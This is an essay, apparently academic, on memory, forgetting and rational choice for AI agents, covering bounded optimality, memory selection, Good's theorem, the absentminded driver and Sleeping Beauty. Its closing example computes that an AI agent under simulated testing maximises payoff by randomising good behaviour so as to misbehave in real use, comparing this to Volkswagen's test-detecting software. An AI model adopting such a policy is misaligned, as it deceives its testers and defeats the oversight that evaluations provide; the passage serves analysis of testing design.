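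The limit also depends on the rule staying the same over time. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, report that an agent needs only three states to make its error as small as it likes if it has an external clock that doesn't count toward its memory. The agent can use the clock to require longer and longer unbroken runs of heads or tails before it changes its mind, without storing how long it has been watching. The limit also depends on a fixed rule in the problem in Cover and Hellman (1970), *The Two-Armed-Bandit Problem With Time-Invariant Finite Memory*, where the agent also chooses which of two experiments to perform next. With a clock, two states are enough for that problem. Berg and colleagues leave such rules out of most of their survey because a clock needs memory of its own, about 20 bits to count a million tosses. But an AI agent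 can usually read the time from the computer it runs on, so a claim about how much memory it needs should include what it can get from outside.

In 2014 the economist Andrea Wilson used a similar model to explain some familiar human biases. Her decision maker has a small number of memory states, receives a stream of signals, and does not know when she will have to act. Her best rule for using this memory makes her slow to leave a state that represents a firm opinion, so she discounts evidence against it. Two people who follow the same rule can see the same evidence and end up with opposite views. In the coin example, if one copy of the three-state agent is in "heads", another is in "tails", and the coin favours heads, the mistaken copy will take about 167 tosses on average to get back even to "unsure".

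Psychologists call this pattern confirmation bias. It is irrational in someone who can consult the full record, but Wilson's result shows that it can be the best available policy for someone who can't. So an AI agent that clings to an old conclusion in its notes isn't necessarily badly designed, unless it had room to store the evidence or could have looked it up.

### Keeping what decisions need

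Real agents have to remember more than which way a coin is biased. Designers of memory for language models usually decide what to keep by how relevant, recent or striking it is, or by how well a summary describes the original. A 2026 preprint, *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026), proposes keeping the differences between histories that affect what the agent should do. It assumes that an agent can use only K memory states when it answers a question, and then defines the loss from taking action a after history h as

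Δ(h, a) = μ*(h) − μ(h, a)

where μ(h, a) is the expected reward from that action and μ*(h) is the expected reward from the best one. A group of histories can share a memory state, at a cost of at most ε, if and only if some single action has a loss of at most ε for every history in the group. Two conversations may have almost nothing in common and still satisfy this. Two nearly identical ones may fail it, for example if the user mentions a nut allergy in only one of them and the question is what to cook.

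Comparing histories in pairs is not enough to find the groups that can share a state. Suppose there are three histories and three restaurants, and each restaurant suits the diners in a different pair of histories. Any two histories could share a state, because one restaurant suits the diners in both, but all three could not, because no restaurant suits the diners in all of them.

Finding the best grouping is hard even for someone who knows every reward in advance. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* proves that deciding whether K states can keep the loss below a given level is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases, and most computer scientists think none exists. The proof uses a known problem called set cover. Each action suits some set of histories, and the agent needs K actions that together suit every history.

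The preprint therefore offers an approximate method, DeMem, which starts with histories grouped together and separates them only when there is good evidence that they need different actions. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about very long conversations, DeMem scored 0.911 with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model and 0.920 with GPT-4.1-mini. The next best memory system, Mnemis, scored 0.888 and 0.906. Both leads are smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 0.04, so the evidence that DeMem beats Mnemis is weak. These two small models did much worse when given the full conversation instead of DeMem's selection from it, scoring only 0.681 and 0.763.

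Another comparison supports the principle more directly. With the same budget when answering, retrieval by similarity of description found 66 per cent of the evidence the questions required, and DeMem found 83 per cent. Similarity between two pieces of text was a poor guide to whether they could share a memory state.

DeMem receives the question before it selects a memory state, an advantage that many agents lack. The budget limits what the agent can use when it answers, not what the system stores beforehand. An agent that writes a note today for use next month can't tell exactly which differences will matter, because it doesn't know what it will have to decide. It can follow the principle only as far as it can predict its future decisions, which is another reason to keep the original record.

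### Which machine, and whose mistake

Critics of bounded optimality can point out that every program is the best one for some machine. If we describe a thermostat as a machine that can run only one program, that program is trivially bounded optimal. We could excuse any failure of memory in the same way, by describing the agent as a machine that could not store what it forgot.

The reply is that we have to fix the machine on independent grounds, such as how much storage the hardware has, before judging the program. The standard is then very demanding. Russell and Subramanian consider chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. That is 2²⁶ bits, which allows 2 to the power 2²⁶ possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the best expected results under tournament conditions, but nobody knows which. A thermostat still meets the standard if its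 hardware allows nothing else, so bounded optimality, like Russell and Norvig's definition, needs a separate test for which systems are agents.

We still have some freedom in choosing what counts as the machine. With a language model, we could treat the computer chips as the machine and the weights as part of the program, and ask whether training found good weights. Or we could treat the model as part of the machine, and ask whether the instructions and note-keeping rules around it make the best use of it. Both questions are sensible, but a system might do well on one and badly on the other.

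Small changes in the machine could also change the verdict, as in the example with the deadline. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, called asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine that is faster or has more memory by some constant factor, its worst-case results in complex environments are at least as good as those of any other program on the original machine. This stops the verdict from depending on minor hardware details. The standard is less useful when memory is tiny, since doubling one bit to two is enough to get the agent through both junctions in the corridor.

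A more serious worry is that bounded optimality judges the designer and not the agent. Russell and Subramanian say that the utility function is external to the agent and defines the problem the designer has to solve. The agent in the corridor didn't decide to store the first cue, so if its program had stored the less valuable one, we would blame the programmer.

This is a fair point about agents with fixed programs, but people did not design their own memories either. Cherniak thinks that natural selection settled some of the basic organisation of human memory, and that culture and individual habit settled the rest. We still criticise people for how they use the memory they have, for example when someone who knows he is forgetful doesn't write down an appointment. So the designer's responsibility for the program doesn't rule out judging the agent's choices, as long as the agent can choose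 what it keeps and looks up.

Many AI agents now choose what to save in their own notes. Finding the best possible set of notes is so hard that it would be unreasonable to require it, but we can ask whether an agent chose sensibly given the information it had. An agent that reads a whole conversation, picks ten lines to save and leaves out the deadline has made a mistake. If the deadline was lost because a fixed rule saves only the last ten lines and it was mentioned earlier, the mistake was the designer's.

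## Whether forgetting is part of reason

Some philosophers and psychologists think that forgetting improves reasoning, even though an agent can lose something it needs, such as a deadline left out of its notes. A few think that reasoning would be impossible without forgetting. If they are right, forgetting is a constitutive requirement of reasoning, and a system that keeps everything is not a rational agent. If forgetting only helps reasoners with limited time and computing power, the same system may be a rational agent that works inefficiently. A more modest claim is that forgetting is permissible, meaning that a reasoner who loses some information hasn't necessarily gone wrong.

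The modest claim is at least sometimes true. The agent listening for the tiger can discard its separate reports and keep only the lead, because it will choose just as well without them. The other two need more argument.

### Nietzsche, Funes and the machine that remembers everything

In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Friedrich Nietzsche described forgetting as an active power, not just the fading of old impressions. It shuts out noise so that the mind has room for new things and can plan ahead. He compared someone in whom this power has failed to a person with bad digestion, who is never finished with anything. In the same passage, he described an opposing power that people need in order to make and keep promises.

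Biologists have since found that forgetting is partly an active process. *The Biology of Forgetting* (Davis and Zhong, 2017) reviews research, much of it on fruit flies, into signals that slowly break down the physical traces of memories. In one pathway, "forgetting cells" release dopamine onto the cells that hold a memory. This supports Nietzsche's description of forgetting, but it doesn't show that reasoning requires forgetting, because brains actively do many things that reasoning may not require.

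Jorge Luis Borges's story *Funes the Memorious* (1942) comes closer to an argument that reasoning requires forgetting. A young man, Ireneo Funes, falls from a horse and afterwards remembers everything he perceives. He can reconstruct a whole day from memory, but doing so takes him another. It bothers him that a dog seen from the side at 3:14 should have the same name as the dog seen from the front a minute later. The narrator suspects that Funes can't really think, because thinking requires forgetting differences and generalising.

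The philosopher Simon Critchley applied a similar idea to AI in a New York Times essay of 27 September 2026. According to *哲學反撲AI* ("Philosophy strikes back at AI"), 林中斌's column in a Taiwanese newspaper, Critchley wrote that an animal unable to forget would be a ruin, crushed by the endless data it carried, rather than super-intelligent. The column also says that machines can instantly retrieve everything they have stored but are weak at judging, and that because they remember everything, nothing stands out. This contrast between retrieval and judgment may be Critchley's or the column's own.

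Language models do not remember everything. A model with 8 billion two-byte weights takes up 16 gigabytes. If it was trained on 15 trillion word fragments averaging four bytes each, the training text took up 60,000 gigabytes, so the weights can hold only a small part of it word for word. Further training can also damage what they already hold. *Decay happens* explains that a neural network has a finite number of connections, and that once it is saturated, adding another pattern disrupts the existing ones. Researchers call this catastrophic interference and have measured related losses in language models. A chatbot without notes also loses each conversation when it ends. Critchley's description fits only a system that saves every transcript and can always retrieve all of them.

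Some things can still stand out in that system. A web search engine stores billions of pages and still puts a few at the top of the list. Ranking is only part of judgment, and the ranking may be poor, but deleting pages at random would not improve it. A vet could remember every dog she had treated, from every angle, and still call them all dogs. To do that, she has to disregard their differences without needing to forget them, whereas Funes's trouble is that he can't disregard anything.

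A real woman, Jill Price, had a milder version of this trouble. Researchers called her AJ before she identified herself. In *How Forgetting Aids Homo Ignorans*, Schooler quotes her letter asking a memory researcher for help and her description of her memory as "a running movie that never stops". Given a date from most of her life, she could describe what had happened to her that day. Yet she relied on sticky notes to organise her time, struggled to memorise dates for history classes, and forgot which of her five keys fitted which lock. Each memory brought up another, so she spent much of her time remembering the past. Her memory was a burden, but she could still reason. She identified her problem, worked out who might be able to help, and wrote to him.

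Whether reasoning requires forgetting depends on what "forgetting" means. If it means erasing records, people may do little of it. *The Epistemology of Forgetting* (Michaelian, 2010) cites psychological evidence that most "forgotten" items are still in long-term memory. People recognise them more often than they would by chance, relearn them faster than new ones, and can often recall them when the right cue returns. The signals that Davis and Zhong describe suggest that brains also lose some traces altogether, so the share of forgotten items that is erased is uncertain. But if people reason well while erasing little, erasure is unlikely to be what makes reasoning possible.

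Forgetting could instead mean keeping most of what one has stored out of mind. It is much more plausible that people need to do this, but a system can do it without losing any stored information. It may also be unnecessary for some reasoners. AIXI, an ideal agent, uses its complete history at every step and avoids Funes's difficulties because it has unlimited computing power.

### Forgetting as a virtue

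Michaelian argues that, for reasoners with limited computing power, a good memory has to forget. He thinks normal human forgetting comes close to a virtue in Aristotle's sense, a mean between the extremes of amnesia and a memory like AJ's. A good memory must forget the right things, not just the right number of things. Michaelian mostly uses "forgetting" to mean that a record has become inaccessible, so that the usual cues no longer bring it back.

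On this account, a good memory is reliable, powerful and fast. A reliable memory produces mostly true beliefs. A memory is powerful in one sense if it lets its owner answer most of her questions, and in another if it produces many true beliefs in answer to each question. Michaelian thinks we need a lot of the first kind of power but only a modest amount of the second. For example, someone trying to remember her phone number wants one number, not every number she has ever had and everything she associates with them.

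Michaelian argues that forgetting helps people by saving time rather than space, since nobody lives long enough to fill a human long-term memory. A larger memory takes longer to search, as Cherniak also pointed out, and Michaelian adds the time it takes to sort through the results. If a search takes too long, the mind will abandon it for something more urgent, or the answer will arrive too late to be useful. Making some records inaccessible therefore lets more searches succeed.

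Forgetting can also make memory more accurate. A memory system can't directly check whether a record is still true, but it can track how often the record is used. As people move house or change jobs, they use their old records less, and these records have also had the most time to become outdated. A system that gradually loses access to rarely used records will therefore lose a disproportionate number of outdated ones. For example, a person who has learned a friend's new address may still give a taxi driver the old one when she is distracted, but she is less likely to do so once the old address has become hard to recall.

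Michaelian raises three objections to the idea that memory should erase an address as soon as it is out of date. People often don't find out that their information is outdated, and brains can't erase records on command. An outdated record may also become correct again, as the old address would if the friend moved back, and restoring access to it is then easier than learning it from scratch.

A memory that keeps only what its owner uses may lose things that are rarely needed but very important, such as the way to the fire exit. Michaelian recognizes that normal human memory follows what people are curious about, and so may drop what it would be in their interest to know. He ends by suggesting that only actual curiosity should count, partly because a memory system can't detect an interest that its owner is unaware of. This may be a fair excuse for such losses in human memory, but it doesn't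 show that they are a virtue. A designer who can mark a note as important should do so, so that the system keeps it even if it is rarely used.

Michaelian also gives an argument that does not depend on limited time. He suggests that a person's beliefs are better as a whole if a larger share of them are about things that interest her, so forgetting trivial ones improves them. This would give even an unlimited reasoner a reason to forget. But suppose two people know the same thousand interesting truths, and one also knows fifty dull ones. If the dull ones never get in the way, it is hard to see what is wrong with knowing them. The argument about search time is much more convincing.

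### Keeping what will probably be needed

The psychologist John Anderson gave the same idea a more exact form, which he called the rational analysis of memory. Retrieving a memory has a cost C, which includes the time spent finding and considering it. If the memory turns out to be useful, there is a gain G. The system can estimate the probability P that a memory is relevant before retrieving it, from how recently and how often it has been useful and from the present situation. It should then consider memories in order of PG − C, starting with the highest, and stop when it reaches one for which

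PG < C

For example, if a useful memory is worth 10 points and considering any memory subtracts 1, the search should stop when the probability that the next memory is relevant falls below 0.1. Schooler compares this to how Google ranks websites against the words in a query.

If human memory works like this, it should make information less accessible at about the rate at which people stop needing it. Anderson and Schooler tested this in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), using three records of what people had needed to recall. The first was the words in New York Times headlines, since readers have to remember what a word refers to when deciding whether to read the article. The second was speech to children, who have to recall what each word means, and the third was a list of the people who had sent Anderson email between March 1985 and December 1989. A graph from the study,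 reproduced by Anderson, Tweney and colleagues (1997), shows that the chance of a word appearing in today's newspaper falls with the number of days since it last appeared, steeply at first and then more slowly, much as human recall does.

Ebbinghaus's experiments on himself show the human side of the comparison. He measured how much work he saved when he relearned a list, compared with learning it for the first time. Anderson and Schooler fitted his results with the formula

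savings = 47.56 × T^(−0.126)

where T is the delay in hours and the savings are a percentage. The formula gives about 48 per cent after an hour, 32 per cent after a day and 21 per cent after 31 days. People often assume that memory works like radioactive decay and loses a constant fraction in each unit of time. If that were so, a memory that lost a third of its strength in the first day would have almost nothing left after a month. Ebbinghaus's memory lost ground much more slowly than that.

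Anderson and Schooler conclude that the same relationships hold in memory and in the environment, including the effect of how earlier uses are spaced. This is good evidence that human forgetting is not just a defect, because there is no particular reason a defect would match the patterns in newspapers and email. But the match is only in general shape. By their own analysis, the speed of recall need not fall at the same rate as the need for a memory. The match also can't show that evolution produced human forgetting to fit these patterns, and headlines are only a rough guide to what people need to remember.

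Schooler notes that most models based on this analysis also assume that every memory has the same gain. That brings back the problem of the fire exit. The formula itself allows gains to differ, and a high enough gain makes it worth considering a memory that is very unlikely to be relevant. With a gain of 1,000 and a cost of 1, the search should continue until P falls below 0.001.

### A simple rule that needs ignorance

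Schooler also describes a case where forgetting seems to improve a decision directly. Suppose someone has to say which of two cities is larger and has heard of only one of them. She can use a simple rule, the recognition heuristic, and pick the one she recognises. This often works because people talk and write more about large cities. If she recognises both, the rule is useless and she has to guess.

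In Schooler's example, she comes across the name of Cape Town 127 times a year, Durban 90 times and Tembisa, a much smaller city, 4 times. In a simple model, the strength of her memory for a name is

ln F − D × ln R

where F is how often she has met the name, R is the number of days since she last did, and D is the rate of forgetting. She recognises a name if its strength is above 1.5. Without forgetting, D is 0, and after one year Tembisa has a strength of ln 4, or about 1.4. She doesn't recognise it, and she correctly judges the other two cities to be larger. After two years she has met the name 8 times, its strength is about 2.1, and she recognises all three cities and has to guess. If D is 0.2 and she last met the name 90 days ago, however, the strength of Tembisa is only about 1.2 after two years, and the rule still works.

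The benefit doesn't last, at least in this simplified model. After three years she has met the name Tembisa 12 times, so its strength is about 1.6 even with forgetting, and the rule fails. She could have avoided the problem by using how often she had met each name. After two years the counts are 254, 180 and 8, which put all three cities in the right order, including Cape Town and Durban, which the recognition heuristic can't separate. So forgetting helps here only because the rule ignores everything except whether she recognises a name. The example shows that an apparent loss can suit the rest of a mind, but a mind with a better rule wouldn't need the loss.

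### Forgetting and generalisation

Borges's narrator thought that generalising required forgetting, and the neuroscientists Blake Richards and Paul Frankland have proposed a modern version of this idea. They argue in a 2017 paper that memory exists to improve decisions, not to carry information through time for its own sake (abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News, *Forgetting Can Make You Smarter*). They say forgetting helps by reducing the influence of outdated information and by preventing overfitting, or learning the accidental details of past cases so closely that one does badly in new ones. Discover's *Why Do We Forget Things* gives an example from the researcher Wimber. If a person remembered every exact detail of being bitten by a dog in the park, she might not know to beware of a different dog in a different park.

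Discover also reports Richards and Frankland's view that such simplified memories are not a side effect of memory's limited power. Their view goes further than that of Michaelian, who argues from limits throughout. If it were right, forgetting might help even a reasoner with unlimited memory.

The comparison with machine learning, which the University of Toronto's *Why forgetting is really important for memory* also makes, counts against the view that forgetting is part of reason. Engineers prevent overfitting by regularization, often by penalizing a model for using a complicated rule to follow its training examples too closely. The penalty makes many details irrelevant to the finished rule, but the examples remain on disk for engineers to reuse.

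Some methods generalise while keeping every example in constant use. To judge whether a new dog is dangerous, a program might compare it with all the dogs on record, find the twenty most similar, and count how many of them bit someone. If it used only the most similar dog, one strange animal could decide the answer and the program would overfit, but among twenty that animal makes little difference. To generalise, the program has to limit the influence of each case, which it can do without erasing any. It does have to search the whole collection for each new dog, so a brain that needs an answer quickly might do better with a blurred memory of dogs in general, but only because of the limit on how fast it can search.

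### Why free evidence can't hurt an ideal agent

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a theorem that an ideal agent never lowers its expected utility by looking at free evidence before a decision. This explains why the benefits of forgetting depend on an agent's limits.

Suppose the agent must choose an action *a*, whose result has utility U(a), and can first look at some evidence that will turn out to be one of several possible results *e*. If she does not look, she has to pick one action to cover all of these possibilities. If she does, she can pick the best action for each. Good's theorem says that

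max over a of Σ P(e) E[U(a) | e] ≤ Σ P(e) × (max over a of E[U(a) | e])

where the sums run over the possible results, P(e) is the probability of each, and E[U(a) | e] is the expected utility of an action given that result. The left side is the value of choosing without looking, and the right side is the value of looking first. The right side can't be smaller, because after looking she is still free to take whatever action she would have taken anyway. It is larger if at least one possible result would make a different action better.

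Good was writing about whether to gather evidence, but his theorem also applies to an agent who looks up a record she made earlier. If keeping and consulting the record is free, she can't expect to do better by losing it. The theorem concerns her average result, calculated with her own probabilities, so she might still do worse in a particular case if the record is misleading.

The proof depends on several conditions. Keeping and consulting the evidence must use no resources and must leave the agent's other information intact. She must update her beliefs by conditionalization, the rule that her new degree of belief in something equals her old one conditional on the new evidence. She must then choose the action with the highest expected utility. Looking at the evidence must not change which actions are available to her or how good their results would be.

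Each benefit of forgetting arises because one of these conditions fails. When a memory is slow to search or short of space, the evidence isn't free. This is the case in Michaelian's main argument, in the rational analysis, and for the agents that must judge a coin with only a few memory states. With interference, keeping one item damages another, as in a saturated neural network. A learner who overfits breaks the updating rule. If she conditionalized on the dog bite, she would give that dog's details only as much weight as her probabilities justified.

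The remaining conditions fail for people who have trouble with self-control or with their feelings. A dieter who knows where the biscuits are may eat them against his own judgment, so he might do better if he forgot. Schooler discusses people who decline to learn their colleagues' pay to avoid feeling envy. The knowledge itself would make the result worse for them, so they couldn't learn the figure and then act as if nothing had changed. Forgetting the truth can also make it easier to deceive others or avoid responsibility.

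### Discounting an old report

Outdated information is the benefit that forgetting's defenders mention most, and it needs a closer look, because the theorem implies that even an old report can't hurt an agent who uses it properly. Suppose a delivery robot visits a depot with a north entrance and a south entrance, only one of which is open at any time. Each hour, the depot switches entrances with probability 0.1. The robot sees that the north entrance is open. An hour later, the probability that it is still open is 0.9, and the probability that the south one is open instead is 0.1, a difference of 0.8. Each further hour multiplies the difference by 0.8, so the correlation between the state of the depot now and its state *k* hours ago is

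0.8^k

After ten hours this is about 0.11. The probability that the north entrance is open is then (1 + 0.11) / 2, or about 0.55, which is slightly better than a guess.

Suppose the robot scores 1 point if it goes to the open entrance and 0 otherwise. It can phone ahead to find out which one is open, but this deducts 0.2 points, leaving it with 0.8. A robot that treats the ten-hour-old report as if it were an hour old assigns probability 0.9 to the north entrance being open, so it goes there without phoning and scores about 0.55 on average. A robot that has forgotten the report assigns equal probability to the two entrances, so it phones and scores 0.8. Forgetting helps here compared with trusting the report too much, but an ideal robot, which remembers the report and discounts it to 0.55, also phones and scores 0.8.

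If phoning takes 0.48 points off the robot's score, the robot is left with 0.52. The forgetful robot still phones, because guessing would earn it 0.5. The ideal robot goes straight to the north entrance and earns about 0.55. So forgetting an old report can be better than misusing it, but it is never better than discounting it and is sometimes worse.

The robot can also use old reports to estimate how often the depot switches, if it doesn't already know. About ten changes in a hundred hourly reports suggest a rate of 0.1 per hour, while forty would suggest that even a report from three hours ago is nearly useless. A robot that erased each report when it went out of date would have no basis for deciding how quickly to discount the next one.

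Facts also change at different rates. Suppose half of the facts an agent has recorded flip with probability 0.1 per step and the other half with probability 0.001. After 50 steps, the old values of the first group are almost worthless, but those of the second still correlate at about 0.90 with the present values, so the average across both groups is about 0.45. An agent that applied the average loss from the first step fifty times would estimate less than 0.01. A mixture like this loses its value quickly at first and then slowly, which may partly explain why the need for words and names in Anderson and Schooler's records didn't decline at a constant rate.

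### Whether selection can replace forgetting

An artificial system can keep all its records and bring only a few of them into the context window. It can date its notes so that it can discount the old ones, and rank them so that it doesn't have to read them all. Michaelian argues that dividing a memory into compartments won't remove the need to forget, because each compartment can grow without limit. Such growth matters less for a computer, which can find an entry in a sorted list of a billion with about 30 comparisons. It may still find thousands of relevant notes, but it can stop reading when the next one isn't worth the time. Anderson's stopping rule works this way, and it doesn't require a system to erase the memories that the search didn't reach.

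If a note ranks so low that no ordinary query brings it up, the system has forgotten it in Michaelian's sense. To that extent, selection is a form of forgetting rather than a replacement for it. The important difference from deletion is that the system can still recover the note. An agent that discovers its ranking was wrong can search again with different words, or read everything from the relevant month. Michaelian gives the same reason for preferring that people lose access to memories rather than have them deleted, so his argument supports careful selection better than it supports erasure.

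Selection has limits. It works on separate records, which a model's weights don't contain. If two patterns in the weights interfere, developers have to change the weights or store one pattern elsewhere. Storage can also run short. Text takes up little space, but a robot's camera recording at 5 megabits per second produces about 54 gigabytes a day. A ranking can also be wrong in ways that the agent never notices, although deciding what to erase carries the same risk, and erasure leaves no chance to correct the mistake.

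Erasure has one advantage over selection, which is that the agent can no longer look something up when it shouldn't, or be made to by someone else. Schooler concludes that the best way to stay ignorant of something is never to store it. An assistant that ranks a customer's password at the bottom of its notes might still give it to a stranger who asks in the right way, and erasing the password prevents this. An ideal agent would never reveal the password, so it would gain nothing by forgetting it, but erasing it is the rational choice for an agent that people can trick.

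## Choosing well when earlier choices are forgotten

An agent that has lost information still has to decide what to do next. If it knows beforehand that it will forget, it can allow for this when it plans. Theorists disagree about whether to judge such an agent by how well it follows the plan that was best at the start, or by whether it does what looks best each time it chooses. The two can seem to conflict.

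### Forgetting what one did, and whether one did it

In 1953 the mathematician Harold Kuhn introduced the idea of perfect recall. An agent with perfect recall remembers everything it did earlier in a problem and what it knew at the time. Game theorists define this formally by drawing the problem as a tree that branches at every choice and every chance event. They group the decision points that the agent can't tell apart into information sets. The agent has perfect recall if all the points in each information set share the same history of the agent's own earlier information sets and actions. An agent with perfect recall can still lack other information. For example, a poker player may remember every card she has seen and every bet she has made without knowing her opponents' cards.

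An agent has imperfect recall if it loses something it knew or did earlier in the same problem. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two forms. A forgetful agent loses an observation or the outcome of an earlier decision. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a footballer who chooses a side for her penalty before the whistle, forgets which side she chose, and has to choose again just before she kicks. She still knows that this is her second choice. An absentminded agent doesn't know whether it has faced the present decision before. In the game tree, a single path passes through the same information set more than once.

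Models of imperfect recall suit machines better than people. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that people forget often but not according to well-specified rules, whereas a designer can specify exactly what an AI agent will forget. One of their examples is an assistant that takes over a car when the driver makes a serious mistake. The assistant has to judge how good the driver is in general, but it isn't allowed to store information about the driver, so it must make that judgment afresh each time.

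The models also cover copies of one program. Suppose a company runs the same language model on two servers, and each copy receives the same request with no information about the other. The copies have the same weights and input, so they follow the same policy. Choosing a good policy for them is the same problem as choosing one for a single agent that will face the request twice and won't remember the first time, because not knowing what the other copy has seen has the same effect as forgetting it. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) similarly treat a team of two people with a common goal as one player who forgets. Treating the copies as one agent is a way of doing the calculation, and it leaves open whether they really are one.

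### The absentminded driver

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published the best-known problem about absentmindedness in 1997. A driver is on a road with two junctions that look the same, and when she reaches one she can't remember whether she has already passed the other. Exiting at the first junction is worth 0, exiting at the second is worth 4, and never exiting is worth 1.

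She can't plan to exit at the second junction, because she won't know when she is there. But she can plan to continue with some probability p at any junction she comes to. She then exits at the second with probability p(1 − p) and never exits with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

on average. This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is worth 4/3.

Now suppose she has adopted this plan and arrives at a junction. In 300 trips she would come to the first junction 300 times and to the second 200 times. In general, the chance that she is at the first is 1/(1 + p), which here is 3/5. If she could now reset her plan and continue with probability q from here on, she would expect

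3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4(1 − q) + q)

which is highest at q = 1/3. By this calculation, resetting the plan raises her expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But a driver who always uses 1/3 gets only 1 on average, no more than if she never exited. If she repeats the reasoning with beliefs that fit her new plan, she moves to 1/2, and further rounds bring her towards 4/9, which is worth about 1.19. She learned nothing unexpected by arriving at a junction, since she always knew she would come to one, yet she seems to have a reason to abandon the best plan for a worse one.

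The economists Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that the driver controls only her present choice. She should take it as given that she follows the original plan at the other junction. If she exits now, she gets 4 if she is at the second junction and 0 otherwise, so exiting is worth

2/5 × 4 = 1.6

If she continues and is at the first junction, she will go on to the second and follow the plan there, which is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If she is already at the second, she gets 1. Continuing is therefore worth

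3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

The two are equal, so she has no reason to depart from the plan. It is also the only stable plan. A driver who always continued would do better to exit now, which would be worth 2 instead of 1, and a driver who always exited would do better to continue.

Their reply is convincing because the resetting calculation assumes a power she doesn't have. A decision to use 1/3 from now on can affect the next junction only if she remembers it when she gets there, and if she could remember that, she could also remember having passed a junction. The calculation is also inconsistent, because it assumes that she used 2/3 at the first junction, although she would have reasoned there exactly as she is reasoning now.

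At a junction she expects 1.6, although the plan's average payoff is only 4/3 per trip. The two differ because averaging over junctions counts a trip twice if she passes the first junction and reaches the second, and those trips have higher payoffs on average.

### Why a random choice helps

Without randomness, the driver can only exit at every junction, which pays 0, or continue at every junction, which pays 1. Choosing randomly can raise her average to 4/3 because it lets her act differently at two junctions she can't tell apart. But with one bit of memory to record that she had passed a junction, she could get 4 every time.

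The driver has to choose at random again at each junction. If she tossed a coin before setting out and stuck to the result, she would only be picking between the two fixed plans, and no mixture of those is worth more than 1. The footballer would do best to toss one coin and use it for both choices, because her shot can succeed only if they match. If she tosses a new coin each time, half her penalties fail before the goalkeeper does anything, and if she always picks the same side, the goalkeeper will learn to dive that way. But as Tewolde and colleagues observe, using one toss for both choices would give her a form of memory. Without that memory, the game has no Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies such that neither player would gain by changing theirs alone.

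Tewolde and colleagues also describe a company that wants to find out what people like, using a recommendation program that runs on many phones that don't communicate with one another during the day. If the program follows a fixed rule, every user sees the same thing and the company learns very little. If each phone picks at random, the company can compare the results. Copies of a language model can vary their choices in the same way if the software picks their outputs partly at random. If an engineer turns the randomness off to make the model more predictable, copies that receive the same text will all do the same thing.

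A single decision maker can benefit from randomizing only if it is absentminded. If it is never absentminded, some plan without randomness is among the best, even if the agent is forgetful. This fits the earlier results on judging a biased coin with little memory, where random rules could do better than fixed ones. An agent with three memory states is absentminded because it keeps returning to the same state without knowing how often it has been there.

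### Sleeping Beauty

The 3/5 probability of being at the first junction came from counting arrivals, a method not everyone accepts. The dispute is clearer in a puzzle that the philosopher Adam Elga discussed in 2000. Researchers put a volunteer called Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, and at the second waking she has forgotten the first. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

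Thirders say Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3, because in 100 repetitions about 50 wakings would follow heads and 100 would follow tails. Halvers say it should be 1/2, because the coin is fair and Beauty knew all along that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. Conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence, doesn't clearly settle the dispute, because it isn't designed for agents that lose information.

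The driver's answer of 3/5 is the one a thirder would give. A halver would give each complete trip its ordinary probability and divide that probability equally among the junctions on the trip. Trips that end at the first junction have probability 1/3. The rest have probability 2/3, and half of that also goes to the first junction, so the driver's probability of being there is 2/3. If she then considers only her present choice, exiting is worth 4/3 and continuing is worth 5/3, so she abandons the best plan.

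The driver can keep her plan by changing her view of what her choice affects. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its present choice causes. Under evidential decision theory, the agent treats that choice as evidence of what it does elsewhere, so a driver who continues with probability q at this junction should assume she does the same at the other. A halver who reasons this way gets the formula 4q − 3q² again and still continues with probability 2/3.

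Beauty can bet badly if her credence in heads is poorly matched with how she evaluates her choices. Suppose that at each waking she can buy a ticket that pays 10 if the coin landed heads. At a price of 4, always buying gains 6 after heads and loses 8 after tails, because she buys twice, so she loses 1 on average. A halver who considers only the ticket in front of her values it at 5 and buys it. At a price of 3, always buying gains 7 after heads and loses 6 after tails, an average gain of 0.5. A thirder who assumes that, after tails, her choice at one waking settles her choice at both would expect to lose about 1.67, so she refuses.

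Tewolde and colleagues therefore pair the thirder's beliefs with causal decision theory and the halver's with evidential decision theory. Following the best plan is rational under either pair, so a good record of choices doesn't show which belief is correct. A designer can avoid the question by working out the best plan before the agent starts, because that calculation doesn't use any belief about which waking or junction the agent has reached.

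### How hard it is to find the best plan

Each pair leads to a test for plans. A plan is a causal equilibrium if the agent never expects to gain by departing from it just once. It is an evidential equilibrium if the agent never expects to gain by changing what it does throughout one information set while keeping the rest of the plan. Any plan that passes the evidential test also passes the causal one. The best plan passes both, but a plan can pass both without being the best.

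A problem about testing AI systems shows the gap. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, consider an agent that a tester runs in simulation before putting it to work. The test is useful only if the agent can't tell a simulation from the real thing. Volkswagen's emissions software failed this condition, because it detected when someone was testing the car. Suppose the agent gets 10 for misbehaving in real use, 1 for behaving well there, and 0 if it misbehaves in a test, which ends its chances. The tester runs a first test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second test with probability 4/5. If g is the probability that the agent behaves well each time it acts, its plan is worth

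(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²) × (10 − 9g)

where the first bracket is the chance that it gets into real use. Always misbehaving is worth 2, and a single departure from that plan would lower this to 1.8, because one good action is usually not enough to get through both tests. So always misbehaving is a causal equilibrium. But the agent's best plan is to behave well about 55 per cent of the time, which is worth 2.43. The evidential test would find this plan, since it considers changing every choice at once.

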